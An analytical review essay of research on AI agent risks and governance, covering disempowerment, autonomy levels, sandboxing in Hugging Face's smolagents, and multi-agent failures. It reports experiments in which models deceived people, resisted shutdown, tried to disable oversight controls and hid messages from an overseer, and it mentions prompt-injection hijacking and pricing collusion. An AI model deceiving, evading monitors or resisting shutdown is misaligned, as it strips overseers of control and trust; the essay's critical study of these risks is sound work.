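Chan and colleagues call it collective disempowerment when a community loses the ability to decide together how to govern itself. People might deliberately hand a public function, such as deciding tax policy, to an AI system, and researchers had already built an experimental system to do this. Or many organisations might each hand over a little control to save money. The combined risk might be serious, even if each organisation's share is too small for it to worry about.

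Taking the power back could be difficult. It is hard to write down an objective that captures what people want, and a system trained on the right objective may still behave quite differently in a new environment. A long series of decisions is also harder to explain than a single one, because one step doesn't show the overall plan. Chan and colleagues draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that political authority loses its legitimacy if people can't know why it makes its decisions. By that argument, people would still lose something under a tax system that worked well but that nobody could explain.

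In 2023 the argument that increasingly agentic systems could disempower people rested mostly on incentives. The experiments behind it showed particular systems pursuing the wrong goals, but did not show societies losing control. Chan and colleagues say disempowerment isn't inevitable, because it would result from collective human decisions.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, later gave the argument a stronger mechanism. One of them, David Krueger, also worked on the 2023 paper. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to do the work. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to represent its citizens, while companies could use their growing wealth to resist attempts to reverse the change. Making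 each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent this, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Their conclusion depends on AI replacing human labour across nearly the whole economy, a far larger change than a company letting an agent file expenses.

Power could also concentrate among people. Chan and colleagues borrow the term "coding elite" from the sociologists Burrell and Fourcade, who use it for software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors, who often move between these roles. This group controls widely used algorithms, which gives it influence over politics as well as markets. Agency could increase that influence in two ways. Making models larger was a fairly dependable way to make them more agentic, and industry already produced most large-scale research results, so big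 laboratories would probably profit most. More agentic systems could also take on work that had been out of reach, such as running a business, which would bring more of society under their owners' control. The first prediction has held up well, since nearly all the products in the 2025 index of agents rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Harms that nobody has identified yet

Machine-learning systems develop some abilities that nobody designed, and Chan and colleagues expected some harms to emerge in the same way. Their first candidate is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by a route its designers didn't foresee, like the boat that circled forever in the game CoastRunners. Economists describe a similar problem with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, larger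 models or longer training could suddenly produce much more reward hacking, because more capable systems are better at finding loopholes. Chan and colleagues feared the same thing in finance, medicine or law, where a company might deploy a system it knew was dangerous if other people would be the ones harmed.

Their other candidate is instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing as a step towards some other goal. Money and staying switched on are useful for almost any purpose, so a system might seek power over people even though nobody asked it to. The evidence in 2023 was slight. Perez and colleagues had found that language models given more reinforcement learning more often expressed a wish to gain wealth or to persuade their operator not to shut them down. Chan and colleagues warn against overstating this, because a model that expresses a goal may never act on it. Later tests make that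 less reassuring. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) cites experiments in which models deceived people, acted to protect their goals and resisted attempts to shut them down. These experiments don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### Why they expected such systems, and whether that makes them fatalists

Chan and colleagues also discuss at length the incentives to build these systems despite the harms. A company saves money if a system needs less supervision, and may also get better results. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that confused human observers and helped it win, which suggests that a system free to choose its own methods can find ones that people would miss. Armies fear falling behind rivals that make decisions without waiting for a person. Scientists want discovery and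 prestige, and the paper quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, saying that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Regulation did little to counter these pressures. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and both it and British policy sorted systems by use, so neither addressed the development of agentic systems as such. Agency could also increase without anyone intending it. For example, adding "let's think step-by-step" to a prompt made language models much better at multi-step reasoning.

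Chan and colleagues accept two points that sceptics might raise: AI researchers have often promised too much, and many deployed systems don't work. They claim only that larger models and more data would produce appreciably more agentic systems without a breakthrough, and that hype and investment would push companies to deploy them even if they were unreliable. The surge of agent products in 2024 and 2025 bears out the forecast about deployment, although those products also benefited from new training methods.

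Critics could accuse a forecast like this of techno-determinism, the belief that technology develops on its own course and society has to adapt. They object that if progress is inevitable, nobody is accountable for it or has a reason to stop it, and that determinists blame technology for harms that have social causes. Chan and colleagues reply that a person can campaign to ban a kind of system and also study how to limit its damage in case the campaign fails. They concede that such research can make deployment seem inevitable, but suggest that careful framing can mostly avoid this. That may not help much, because companies can cite the research however they like. Their list of incentives is a better defence, since governments can change what is profitable or legal.

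### An agency threshold and other remedies

Fairness audits usually happen after a system's release. Chan and colleagues suggest running small studies and simulations beforehand. They stress that any possible harm these reveal is a reason to investigate further, but that finding none doesn't show the system is safe. They also want developers to document what a system appears to be optimising for, and researchers to devise ways to measure agency.

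Chan and colleagues' most distinctive proposal, which depends on measuring agency, is that society could agree on a threshold of agency and forbid any system above it in certain sectors, such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. As a precedent, they cite a campaign by researchers in their own field against using deep learning to predict criminality. They also suggest limiting the computing power used for training, which they admit would create serious privacy risks, and having a regulator approve algorithms before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

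OpenAI's practices let a company use a very agentic system if it takes enough precautions, while a threshold on agency would rule some systems out however careful the company was. A threshold would help if precautions fail or nobody can be sure that a deployer has taken them. But Chan and colleagues don't say where to set it or who should do so, and a single threshold is awkward because agency has four dimensions. A system with high underspecification and no direct impact may be much safer than one with low underspecification and high direct impact.

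Boddy and Joseph, who cite the 2023 paper, try to make limits of this kind enforceable. They would train simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity to estimate three traits: how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Engineers could then adjust that activity to strengthen or weaken each trait. Regulators could set limits for each sector and a ceiling across all sectors, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. Boddy and Joseph say the method still needs testing. Even if it works, it measures only the model, not the systems the deployer has connected it to. An agent with low readings on all three traits could still cause a blackout if it controlled a power grid and made a mistake.

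### From harms to identifiers

Alan Chan, the paper's lead author, went on to study what information outsiders would need to govern agents. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) condense the four characteristics into one definition of agency and consider three kinds of measure. Identifiers would let a bank or website know that it is dealing with an agent, and perhaps whose agent it is. Real-time monitoring would catch problems as they happen, and activity logs would let investigators reconstruct events afterwards.

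Monitoring across agents could reveal some harms that no single company would see. If many agents set prices, for example, a monitor could flag when those prices start moving together, the kind of pattern renters alleged in the RealPage case. But information about agents is also information about their users, and a few cloud companies could end up watching much of society. Monitoring could therefore add to the concentration of power that Chan had warned about a year earlier. The 2024 paper calls for more study before anyone adopts the measures, and acknowledges that people who can see a harm may still lack the power to stop it.

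Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the work on identifiers more specific in *IDs for AI Systems*, which proposes an ID for each instance of a system, usually one user's session. An agent's ID could lead an investigator to its past incidents or the company running it, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history. They recommend only limited experiments. A payment service might slow down requests from agents without IDs, for example, but shouldn't refuse them. IDs would also need protection against forgery, and anyone relying on them, such as a bank, would have to trust the issuer.

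In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues extend the idea to a range of shared systems outside the agent. They compare training an agent to behave well with teaching people to drive, which doesn't remove the need for traffic lights and speed cameras. Some of their proposals link an agent to a legally responsible person, as a number plate links a car to its driver. Others govern how agents deal with one another, or let people report incidents and undo an agent's actions. To keep the scope manageable, they leave out diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment. Their proposals are easier to act on than the earlier ones, but they omit the hardest harms raised in 2023, as the developers' guidance does.

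Some of these ideas have since reached practical guidance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats IDs for individual agent instances and logs of their actions as foundational controls, and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires logging. The logs are meant to help investigators trace what led to a failure, so they would be less useful for a harm like the one alleged over rents, where every agent might have worked as intended.

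## Hugging Face researchers, 2025: the case against fully autonomous agents

Chan and colleagues suggested that society might put a limit on agency but didn't say where. Two years later, in February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues proposed where to set it. They argued that developers could keep building agents with some autonomy, but should not build systems that write and run their own code beyond limits people have set in advance. The hardest test of their argument is the software library for building agents published by Hugging Face, where they work.

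Mitchell and colleagues prefer "autonomy" to "agency" because they doubt that software has any of the beliefs, desires or reasons for acting that philosophers usually use to explain agency. Their scale of autonomy measures how much of a program's course the software determines, not how long it runs alone, so their "autonomy" is still close to what Chan and colleagues called agency.

### Five levels of agent

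Mitchell and colleagues adapted their scale from a Hugging Face post introducing the smolagents library. At each level, the machine-learning model takes over another decision about what the program does. The table shows how a customer's email asking for a refund would be handled at each of the five levels. This example doesn't come from their paper.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still decide | The refund email |
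|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Which functions run, how and when | The model summarises the email and staff do the rest |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path | The model sends the email to the refunds process, not to complaints |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Which functions run | The model fills in the order number and the amount |
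| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | The model checks the order, issues the refund, writes to the customer and stops when the job seems done |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it also runs | Nothing, in the authors' account | The model writes its own program to process the refund |

At the first four levels, people have written every function the software can use. A multi-step agent may use its tools in an order its developer didn't expect, but it can't use a tool that nobody gave it. At the fifth level, an agent can make its own tools, so the developer can no longer list everything it might do. This explains why Mitchell and colleagues oppose building agents at that level.

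The scale is rougher than it looks. At the tool-call level, people supposedly decide which functions run, but the accompanying sample code has the model choose both the tool and its settings. At the top level, the sample code still begins with a user's request, so a person sets the goal. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), a blog post from the month before with an earlier version of the analysis, also had the developer define the agent's high-level functions at the top level. Someone also still chooses the computer the agent runs on and the accounts it can open. "Nothing" is therefore too strong, even for the agents that worry the authors most.

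### Fourteen values

To find out how risk changes along the scale, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm they bring. Their sources included product descriptions, surveys of professionals by companies such as Deloitte, a firm's account of deploying its own agents, research papers and news articles. They looked for recurring selling points and settled on 14 values for which the sources described benefits, risks or both. They then considered how increasing autonomy affects each value.

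They found three patterns. Inherent risks come from the underlying model, so even a simple processor has them. Amplified risks get worse with autonomy. For some values, autonomy brings both risks and opportunities, so its net effect could be good or bad. A value can fit more than one pattern, as the table shows.

| Value | Something that could go wrong | Inherent in the model? | As autonomy increases |
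|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One mistake leads to others until the conclusion is misleading | Yes | Risk rises |
| Consistency | Similar requests produce different results | Yes | Risk rises |
| Flexibility | An agent that can shop from a bank account drains it | No | Risk rises |
| Humanlikeness | A user becomes emotionally dependent on the agent | Yes | Risk rises |
| Privacy | An agent with access to phone calls posts about them | No | Risk rises |
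| Safety | Harmless steps combine into a dangerous one | No | Risk rises |
| Security | An attacker takes over the agent and steals data | No | Risk rises |
| Trust | A user relies on the agent when it happens to be wrong | Yes | Risk rises |
| Truthfulness | An agent spreads a false story on several platforms | Yes | Risk rises |
| Assistiveness | An agent replaces workers instead of helping them | No | Could go either way |
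| Efficiency | People spend hours tracing and repairing an agent's errors | No | Could go either way |
| Equity | Biased training data leads to unfair treatment | Yes | Could go either way |
| Relevance | Personalised results harden a user's prejudices | No | Could go either way |
| Sustainability | Running the models uses energy and drinking water | Yes | Could go either way |

Equity is one value that agents could either harm or help. An agent that behaves more like a worker than a tool is more likely to put someone out of work, which makes inequality worse. But a meeting assistant that shows how long each person has spoken might help quieter colleagues be heard.

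The ratings are Mitchell and colleagues' own judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. The main text rates equity as able to go either way and humanlikeness as a rising risk, but the detailed table at the end of the paper reverses the two. The blog post, published a month earlier, had 16 values, including speed and scientific progress, which the paper leaves out. These differences don't undermine the paper's argument, since the researchers don't claim that the list is complete. But a count of how many risks rise with autonomy means little when the list could easily have been longer or shorter.

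### Safety, security and trust

Mitchell and colleagues consider safety the most worrying value because people can die when it fails, and because such failures often lead to other harms. They accept that agents could also save lives, for example if a robot defused a bomb or worked in a factory too dangerous for people. But an agent's steps may each look safe and still combine into something harmful, which is hard to prevent by checking one step at a time. It may also be unclear whether an agent could find a way around a guardrail, or whether the guardrail's wording creates a new problem. With a surgical robot or a missile system, such failures could kill people.

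An agent that operates a computer through its ordinary screens can also delete files, post under the user's name or pay with a stored credit card. The computer registers these as the user's own actions, so they trigger no alert. Guardrails cover only the actions people anticipated, and greater autonomy lets an agent take more actions that nobody anticipated. Mitchell and colleagues see a direct conflict between limiting these risks and commercial aims, because broader access, longer chains of action and less supervision make agents more capable.

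The researchers see a small possible security benefit, since an agent might keep a transaction confidential from everyone except the company providing it. But agents often handle sensitive data and act without a person checking every step. An agent might disclose secrets even if everyone instructing it meant well, and an attacker who hijacked it could make it do so. Stolen information might ruin the user's reputation or finances, and it might identify other people for the attacker to target.

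Mitchell and colleagues think the fifth level creates a new kind of security risk. At lower levels, the developer controls the code an agent can use and can, for example, block all communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code might open a channel the developer never considered. But many of the attacks that worry Microsoft and Anthropic don't require new code. A hidden instruction to forward ten emails to a stranger works on any ordinary multi-step agent that can read and send email. A developer could block outside messages, but few people would buy an email assistant with that restriction.

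Unlike with the other values, Mitchell and colleagues find no material on how agents benefit or harm trust, and say only that companies should build systems that deserve it. Misplaced trust makes the other risks worse, particularly because people are more likely to trust a system's errors when it is usually right. Someone who has watched an agent process two hundred invoices correctly has little reason to check the next one. The more the agent can do, the more harm an unnoticed error could cause.

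All three values support the claim that risk rises with autonomy, but they give less support to drawing the line at the fifth level. In the detailed table, Mitchell and colleagues say that the interaction risks of multi-step agents are already "impossible to predict or prevent" and that complex chains make validation impossible. If so, much of the case against fully autonomous agents also applies to agents they would allow. They could reply that the benefits of multi-step agents make up for these risks, so their argument depends heavily on how they weigh benefits.

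### The argument, and whether risk rises with autonomy

The case against full autonomy has four steps:

1. Risks to people increase as users hand more control to an agent.
2. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints, so it could override human control altogether.
3. Such agents have no clear benefit, but many foreseeable harms.
4. Developers should therefore not build them. Semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, may be worth their risks, depending on how autonomous they are, what they do and how people are involved.

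Risk plausibly increases as people hand over control, but Mitchell and colleagues' method can't show by how much. They drew on surveys and news articles, which show what harms people describe but not how often those harms happen. The paper has no incident rates and doesn't compare the harm done by agents at different levels of autonomy. Risk might climb steadily, or it might stay modest until agents begin to write code and then jump. A ban at the fifth level makes most sense if there is a jump, and nobody can tell from a collection of statements whether there is one.

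Autonomy may not be the main thing to measure. An agent with only a payment function and bad judgement could drain a bank account, while one that writes whatever code it likes on a sealed computer with nothing valuable on it can do very little harm. An insurer would surely ask where an agent can operate and how many systems it connects to before asking whether it writes code. Mitchell and colleagues describe how agents vary in these ways, but the differences don't affect an agent's place on the five-level scale.

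The paper's historical example is a false alarm in the American missile-warning system. According to Mitchell and colleagues, computers in 1980 wrongly indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another. The footnote, however, cites a news article about a 1979 scare. NORAD, the command responsible for the warnings, had false alarms in both years, so the reference may just be badly chosen.

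A bigger problem is that the example doesn't show that a more autonomous system makes more mistakes. The warning computers reported to people, who decided what to do, so they would be close to a simple processor on the five-level scale. The incident is good evidence that a trivial fault can nearly cause a catastrophe and that a person should check before anyone takes an irreversible step. It also suggests how bad the result might have been if the computers could have launched a response themselves. Like the bank account, it suggests that what a system has access to matters at least as much as how it works.

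### What "beyond predefined constraints" rules out

Mitchell and colleagues sometimes describe a fully autonomous agent without the words "beyond predefined constraints." In their table of levels, the top level requires only that the model creates and executes new code. In the passage on security, they again equate full autonomy with writing and running new code, without mentioning constraints.

The choice of definition determines whether the position affects ordinary products. Programmers have for some time used agents that write and run code in their daily work. Dettmers (2026), in *use agents or be left behind*, describes eight months of automating his own work, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code. Under the looser definition, anyone who lets such a tool write a script and run it is using a fully autonomous agent, and the position calls for an end to a large and popular kind of software.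 Under the stricter one, a coding agent inside a sandbox is semi-autonomous because somebody set the limits beforehand. The position then rules out only agents with no effective limits, which few companies would admit to building.

The authors probably meant the stricter reading, since the definition in their introduction is the most careful. The January blog post supports it too, because it warns about code "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer". But the post also suggests that the developer should control the options, rather than relying on a sandbox alone. A sandbox usually limits where code runs and what it can touch, not what code the agent can write. An agent in a sandbox could therefore meet the paper's definition of a constrained system while writing code that is unconstrained by the blog post's standard.

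The definition also doesn't depend on whether anyone is supervising the agent. In *Managed Agents*, the French AI company Mistral offers an agent that works on its own for hours or days while the customer stays in control of "what it can reach and do". The customer chooses the tools and environment and decides which actions need approval. These constraints are set in advance, so by the strict definition the agent isn't fully autonomous, even if nobody looks at its work for days. Mitchell and colleagues would presumably still worry about it, because they also object to the lack of supervision over individual steps.

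Sandboxes can also fail, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed, and an agent designed to be semi-autonomous could then become fully autonomous by accident. Mitchell and colleagues partly anticipated this problem by asking for ways to verify that agents stay within their intended limits and cannot override what people specify. Without such verification, a developer who promises not to build a fully autonomous agent can't be sure they have kept that promise.

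### Hugging Face's own library

These questions of definition also apply to Hugging Face's own smolagents library. By default, it gives developers an agent that writes its actions as Python code, though they can instead use a version that picks from a list of tools. The *smolagents documentation* includes a scale of agency much like the paper's, with "Code Agents" in the top rank because the model acts in code and can create its own tools or start other agents.

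In a tutorial for the library, Hugging Face describes it as a drawback of the tool-calling version that developers must define every possible action in advance. Mitchell and colleagues value that restriction because it lets developers limit the damage an agent can do.

Hugging Face did put limits on its code-writing agents. According to an early edition of its *Secure code execution*, the code ran by default on the user's own computer, inside an interpreter the developers had built for it. The interpreter allowed only the software packages the user had listed, capped the number of operations and refused any operation not defined beforehand. The developers had never seen it cause damage, but they admitted that it was "not watertight". For example, an agent allowed to use a harmless image-processing package could fill the hard drive with thousands of saved pictures. For maximum security, they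 recommended a remote sandbox.

The advice later became firmer. A subsequent edition of Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* describes isolation from the user's computer as the only secure way to run code written by a model. By May 2026, *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026) offered five ways to run the code in a sandbox. Mitchell and colleagues thank the same Aymeric Roucher for significant contributions to their paper, so they almost certainly knew how the library worked.

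Whether a smolagents agent is fully autonomous depends on the person who sets it up. With a short list of packages and a tight sandbox, it meets the strict definition of a semi-autonomous agent. If the same person allows powerful packages and runs it on a laptop full of saved passwords, it comes close to the full autonomy described in the paper. A company can consistently supply code-writing agents and oppose unlimited ones, but the settings of a single product can determine which kind a user runs. "Should not be run without limits" would fit this case better than the paper's "should not be developed", because a developer may have built an acceptable agent that a user makes unacceptable in a minute.

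### Whether full autonomy has no clear benefit

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that they find no clear benefit of fully autonomous agents, but their detailed table lists a benefit at that level for six of the 14 values. These benefits include complete automation of complex processes, integration with any other system, and possible breakthroughs on environmental problems. In the main text, they also say that accurate systems could make people more efficient as autonomy rises, and that the ability to find unforeseen solutions grows with autonomy.

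The two statements can be reconciled. A benefit at the fifth level is a reason to build such agents only if the fourth level can't provide most of it, and many people would be content with a multi-step agent that automates nearly everything. Perhaps "clear" also excludes benefits that exist mainly in marketing. But then harms should meet the same standard, and Mitchell and colleagues ask only that they be "foreseeable". They could defend the double standard as caution, because a lost benefit is usually easier to recover than a lost life. That argument would be reasonable, but better if they made it openly.

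Code-writing agents have some advantages over agents that choose from a list. The developers of smolagents argue that code lets an agent combine actions, store results and reuse a procedure. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the library's code-writing agent needs 30% fewer steps. That is a company's claim about its own product, and saving steps is a small benefit compared with the harm of a serious accident. Still, it is a measurable benefit of writing code, the ability that the paper's table uses to define the top level.

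The paper's claim that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit depends on the definition of full autonomy. If every agent that writes code is fully autonomous, the paper's conclusion would change a great deal in practice, but the claim becomes hard to maintain. If only agents without limits count, ordinary coding agents are semi-autonomous, and their benefits don't contradict the claim. The conclusion is then much easier to accept, but it would require much less of the companies that sell agents.

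### The objections the authors answer

Mitchell and colleagues discuss two opposing views. One is that agents don't need to be separated into levels, and most scholars and marketing departments don't separate them. They reply that this has caused confusion about what an agent is, and that without levels nobody can single out the one they consider dangerous. This dispute is more about vocabulary than danger, since someone could accept the five levels and still want to build the fifth.

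Supporters of building fully autonomous agents say such systems could help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error and irrationality. Some also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can do, to be fully autonomous, and they hope it would tackle climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues answer that if anyone develops AGI, people should always keep some control over it. Their answer assumes that a system could deliver these gains under human control. Supporters might disagree, especially those who want autonomous agents to compensate for human error.

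The paper doesn't address a more difficult objection. Many developers would agree that people should keep some control over agents, but say that people already have that control through sandboxes, permissions and a stop button. To answer them, the paper would have to explain which limits are enough. It recommends reliable ways to override an agent and clear boundaries on what it may do, but doesn't say how strict a boundary must be before an agent that writes code becomes acceptable. Its argument also needs an answer to the rivalry that Chan and colleagues described, in which a company builds a risky system because it expects a competitor to build it first.

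### A similar title with a different target

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers and users to adopt clear levels of autonomy, but researchers have not agreed on a single scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which cites their paper, is one later proposal. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden made another in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* in July 2025. They cite Mitchell and colleagues for the observation that risk rises with autonomy, but they define full autonomy differently.

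Adewumi and colleagues use a three-level scale from 1990. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, one at the second can also adapt to changes around it, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They define full autonomy as the third level without responsible human oversight. By that definition, a coding agent with unrestricted access to a company's servers isn't fully autonomous as long as it is working on a task somebody gave it, although Mitchell and colleagues would strongly object to it. A system that chose its own goals but could act only through a fixed set of functions would be a multi-step agent on the Hugging Face scale, but Adewumi and colleagues would forbid it if it had no responsible human oversight.

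Adewumi and colleagues offer 12 arguments, ranging from a threat to human existence to job losses and biased decisions. Some rest on experiments, which Mitchell and colleagues mostly lack. Adewumi and colleagues cite tests in which advanced models, strongly prompted to pursue a goal, tried to disable human oversight controls. These tests bear directly on the fear that an agent might override its limits, but because the prompting was strong, they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

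Other evidence in the paper is weaker. The appendix lists 15 cases, among them a chatbot that praised Hitler, a hacked robot vacuum cleaner and job cuts at Microsoft. Most involve chatbots or language models with little ability to act alone, so they can't show that greater autonomy makes things worse. Adewumi and colleagues also cite counts of AI incidents in the news from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The counts stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose to over 600 after February 2023. The rise began shortly after ChatGPT launched, when far more people began using AI and far more journalists began writing about it. The counts also don't separate incidents by how autonomous the system was.

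They do answer opponents whom Mitchell and colleagues leave out. They respond to the claim that companies' safety frameworks are sufficient by saying that these don't guarantee safety. That is true, but human oversight, their own remedy, doesn't guarantee it either. They respond to the claim that AI could never rationally change its own goals by saying that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence. They also reject any time limit on their position, because some of their arguments would apply to AI systems of any date.

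The weakness of their position is that it is nearly true by definition. If full autonomy includes having no responsible oversight, then "AI must not be fully autonomous" largely means that AI needs responsible oversight, which few developers would deny. Adewumi and colleagues leave developers and other interested parties to decide what that oversight should be in each case. They also concede that autonomous weapons at the second level, without oversight, would be enough to threaten humanity. If so, the stakes and the quality of oversight matter more than whether a system has reached the highest level.

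### Control without a division of responsibility

Mitchell and colleagues stress the control that people give up to machines and say little about diffused responsibility, the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a harm that many parties contributed to. Accountability isn't one of the 14 values, though they raise it when discussing autonomous weapons. They note that agents involve delegating decisions but don't ask who would be responsible for an agent if one company trained the model, another built the product and a customer ran it.

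Their account divides control between the human and the system. A user and a developer are both "human" on this scale, although the blog post had referred specifically to the developer. Treating them as one party hides some transfers of control between people. Someone who lets an agent manage their email gives up some control to the software and some to the company that wrote its instructions and can change them. Chan and colleagues had already worried about power moving to technology companies in this way.

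Developers sometimes covered a subject more fully than outside critics did. Mitchell and colleagues took a firmer position on loss of control than OpenAI did in 2023, because they named a kind of agent that nobody should build, however careful the company. But OpenAI's white paper explains in much more detail how the model developer, the deployer and the user should divide their duties. Mitchell and colleagues address their ban to developers in general and don't propose who should enforce it or who should pay if somebody builds such an agent anyway.

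## Civil-society and multi-agent accounts: harms beyond the single deployment

Mitchell and colleagues focus on control and say little about what happens when agents working for different people deal with one another, or when millions of people rely on assistants from the same few companies. Other outside accounts, from researchers who study groups of agents and from British policy organisations, start with these situations. Many of the harms they describe can occur without a malfunction, an attacker or a careless user.

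### Sound agents with bad joint outcomes

The most systematic account is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems. The report covers only risks that would not arise in much the same way with a single AI system. It sorts them into types and illustrates them with real events, earlier research and three small new experiments. Several of its more than 40 authors worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta, so the account comes partly from inside the industry.

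Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, the agents have the same goal but their actions don't fit together. In conflict, their goals differ, and they reach a result that could have been better for some without being worse for the others. In collusion, they cooperate where people want them to compete.

To illustrate miscoordination, the researchers simulated two cars on a two-lane road with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. They trained one language model on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. If each car followed its own rules, together they blocked both lanes. The pair blocked the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for two models without this training. The setup is artificial, since nobody should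 send a car trained on Indian rules onto an American road, and Hammond and colleagues say it may not reflect real driving. It still shows the limits of testing agents separately, because each model would probably have passed a test with cars that followed its own rules.

Hammond and colleagues use restaurant bookings as their everyday example of conflict. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This suits the user, but if everyone's assistant did it, restaurants would look full, turn away anyone who phoned for a table, and then stand half empty. They also cite a test in which language models shared resources such as the fish in a lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

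The evidence for collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing programs from 2017. Researchers found that the programs raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. The stations' owners needn't have agreed on anything. If a rival matches a price cut within minutes, the cut wins few customers, and a program that learns from experience may stop cutting prices. In the American rent case, by contrast, tenants alleged that landlords were pooling private information through one supplier. Higher margins don't show what the programs learned, but Hammond and colleagues think the German results strongly suggest collusion. They add that competition law may not cover it, partly because it is hard to say that a simple program intends anything.

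Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable. The restaurant assistant does exactly what its user wants, and a more capable one would do it faster. Developers' guidance aims largely to make agents follow their users' wishes reliably, which doesn't help the person who can't get a table.

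The report also lists seven risk factors, each of which can lead to more than one kind of failure. In the table, the examples for selection pressures and commitment are invented, and the others come from the report.

| Risk factor | How it does damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something another needs and has a reason to hide it | A simulated trading agent learns to mislead other traders about the market |
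| Network effects | Faults spread or grow through the links between agents | A news story becomes less accurate each time a model rewrites it |
| Selection pressures | Competition favours agents with bad habits | A company keeps the agents that win most negotiations, and they are the ones that lie |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep reacting to one another's reactions | Two simple pricing bots on Amazon end up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
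| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't withdraw a threat | An agent carries out a threat that no longer serves anyone |
| Emergent agency | A group can do what none of its members can | Several models that each seem safe complete separate steps of a cyberattack |
| Multi-agent security | Connections give attackers new routes | One doctored image spreads hidden instructions from agent to agent |

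Hammond and colleagues tested the news example. They took 100 BuzzFeed articles and had one model write ten factual questions about each. A second model, GPT-3.5, repeatedly rewrote the articles in different styles, such as a version for teenagers. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new text. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The styles probably account for some of the loss, since a humorous version will drop details, and newer models might preserve more. But an editor comparing any one rewrite with the previous version might find little to object to.

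OpenAI advises monitoring an agent with a second AI system, which works only if the two systems don't cooperate against the people relying on them. Hammond and colleagues cite a relevant study in which one model had to hide a message in ordinary text so that another could read it and an equally capable overseer wouldn't notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. Because the researchers told the models to do this, the result is evidence of ability, but not of whether models would do it without being told. It is still a reason to test a monitor together with the agent it watches.

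The paper acknowledges that most of these risks have not yet emerged. Apart from the petrol stations and a few other markets, its evidence comes largely from simulations, many of them with models that are now several generations old. It also says it almost entirely neglects the benefits of having many agents, such as helping people who want to cooperate.

### Assistants whose makers have other interests

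The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank that works on AI and data, is more concerned with the relationship between people and the companies behind their assistants. Its *How can (A)I help?* describes an AI assistant as a system that people talk to in ordinary language and that may also act for them. This definition covers therapy and companionship as well as web browsing, so it is broader than most developers' definitions of an agent. The project combines a literature review, legal analysis, expert interviews and work with members of the public.

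The legal part appeared in December 2025. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) reports that the law firm AWO did the analysis and that no legislation specifically covers these assistants. The study tested the law against four scenarios, and Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* reports significant gaps in all four. In one scenario, people could lose income or access to entitlements.

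In another scenario, someone talks to an AI companion about many things, including politics. The companion gradually reflects and reinforces one ideology, and the user's views become more intolerant. A regulator would struggle to find the moment when something went wrong. Each reply might be polite and accurate enough, and the user might be pleased with the service. The seven practices in OpenAI's white paper would do little here, because there is no large payment to approve and a log would show friendly conversations. Shavit and colleagues do mention that some models pander to users' perceived beliefs, but they treat this as a failure to serve the user's true goals. The Ada study also counts the influence on public opinion as a harm.

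Hammond and colleagues imagine someone who gets news from one AI agent and social media posts from another. Each agent adjusts to the user's beliefs, which the other has already helped shape, so together they can entrench those beliefs faster than either could alone.

Accounts of the study's conclusion differ in strength. MLex quotes it as "no meaningful protection" from the law, while *Advanced AI Assistants*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, quotes the milder "insufficient protection". Tech Policy Press adds that the law is an awkward fit at best where it does apply, which suggests the milder wording is safer. Scenarios are useful for finding gaps in the law, but they don't measure how many people have been harmed.

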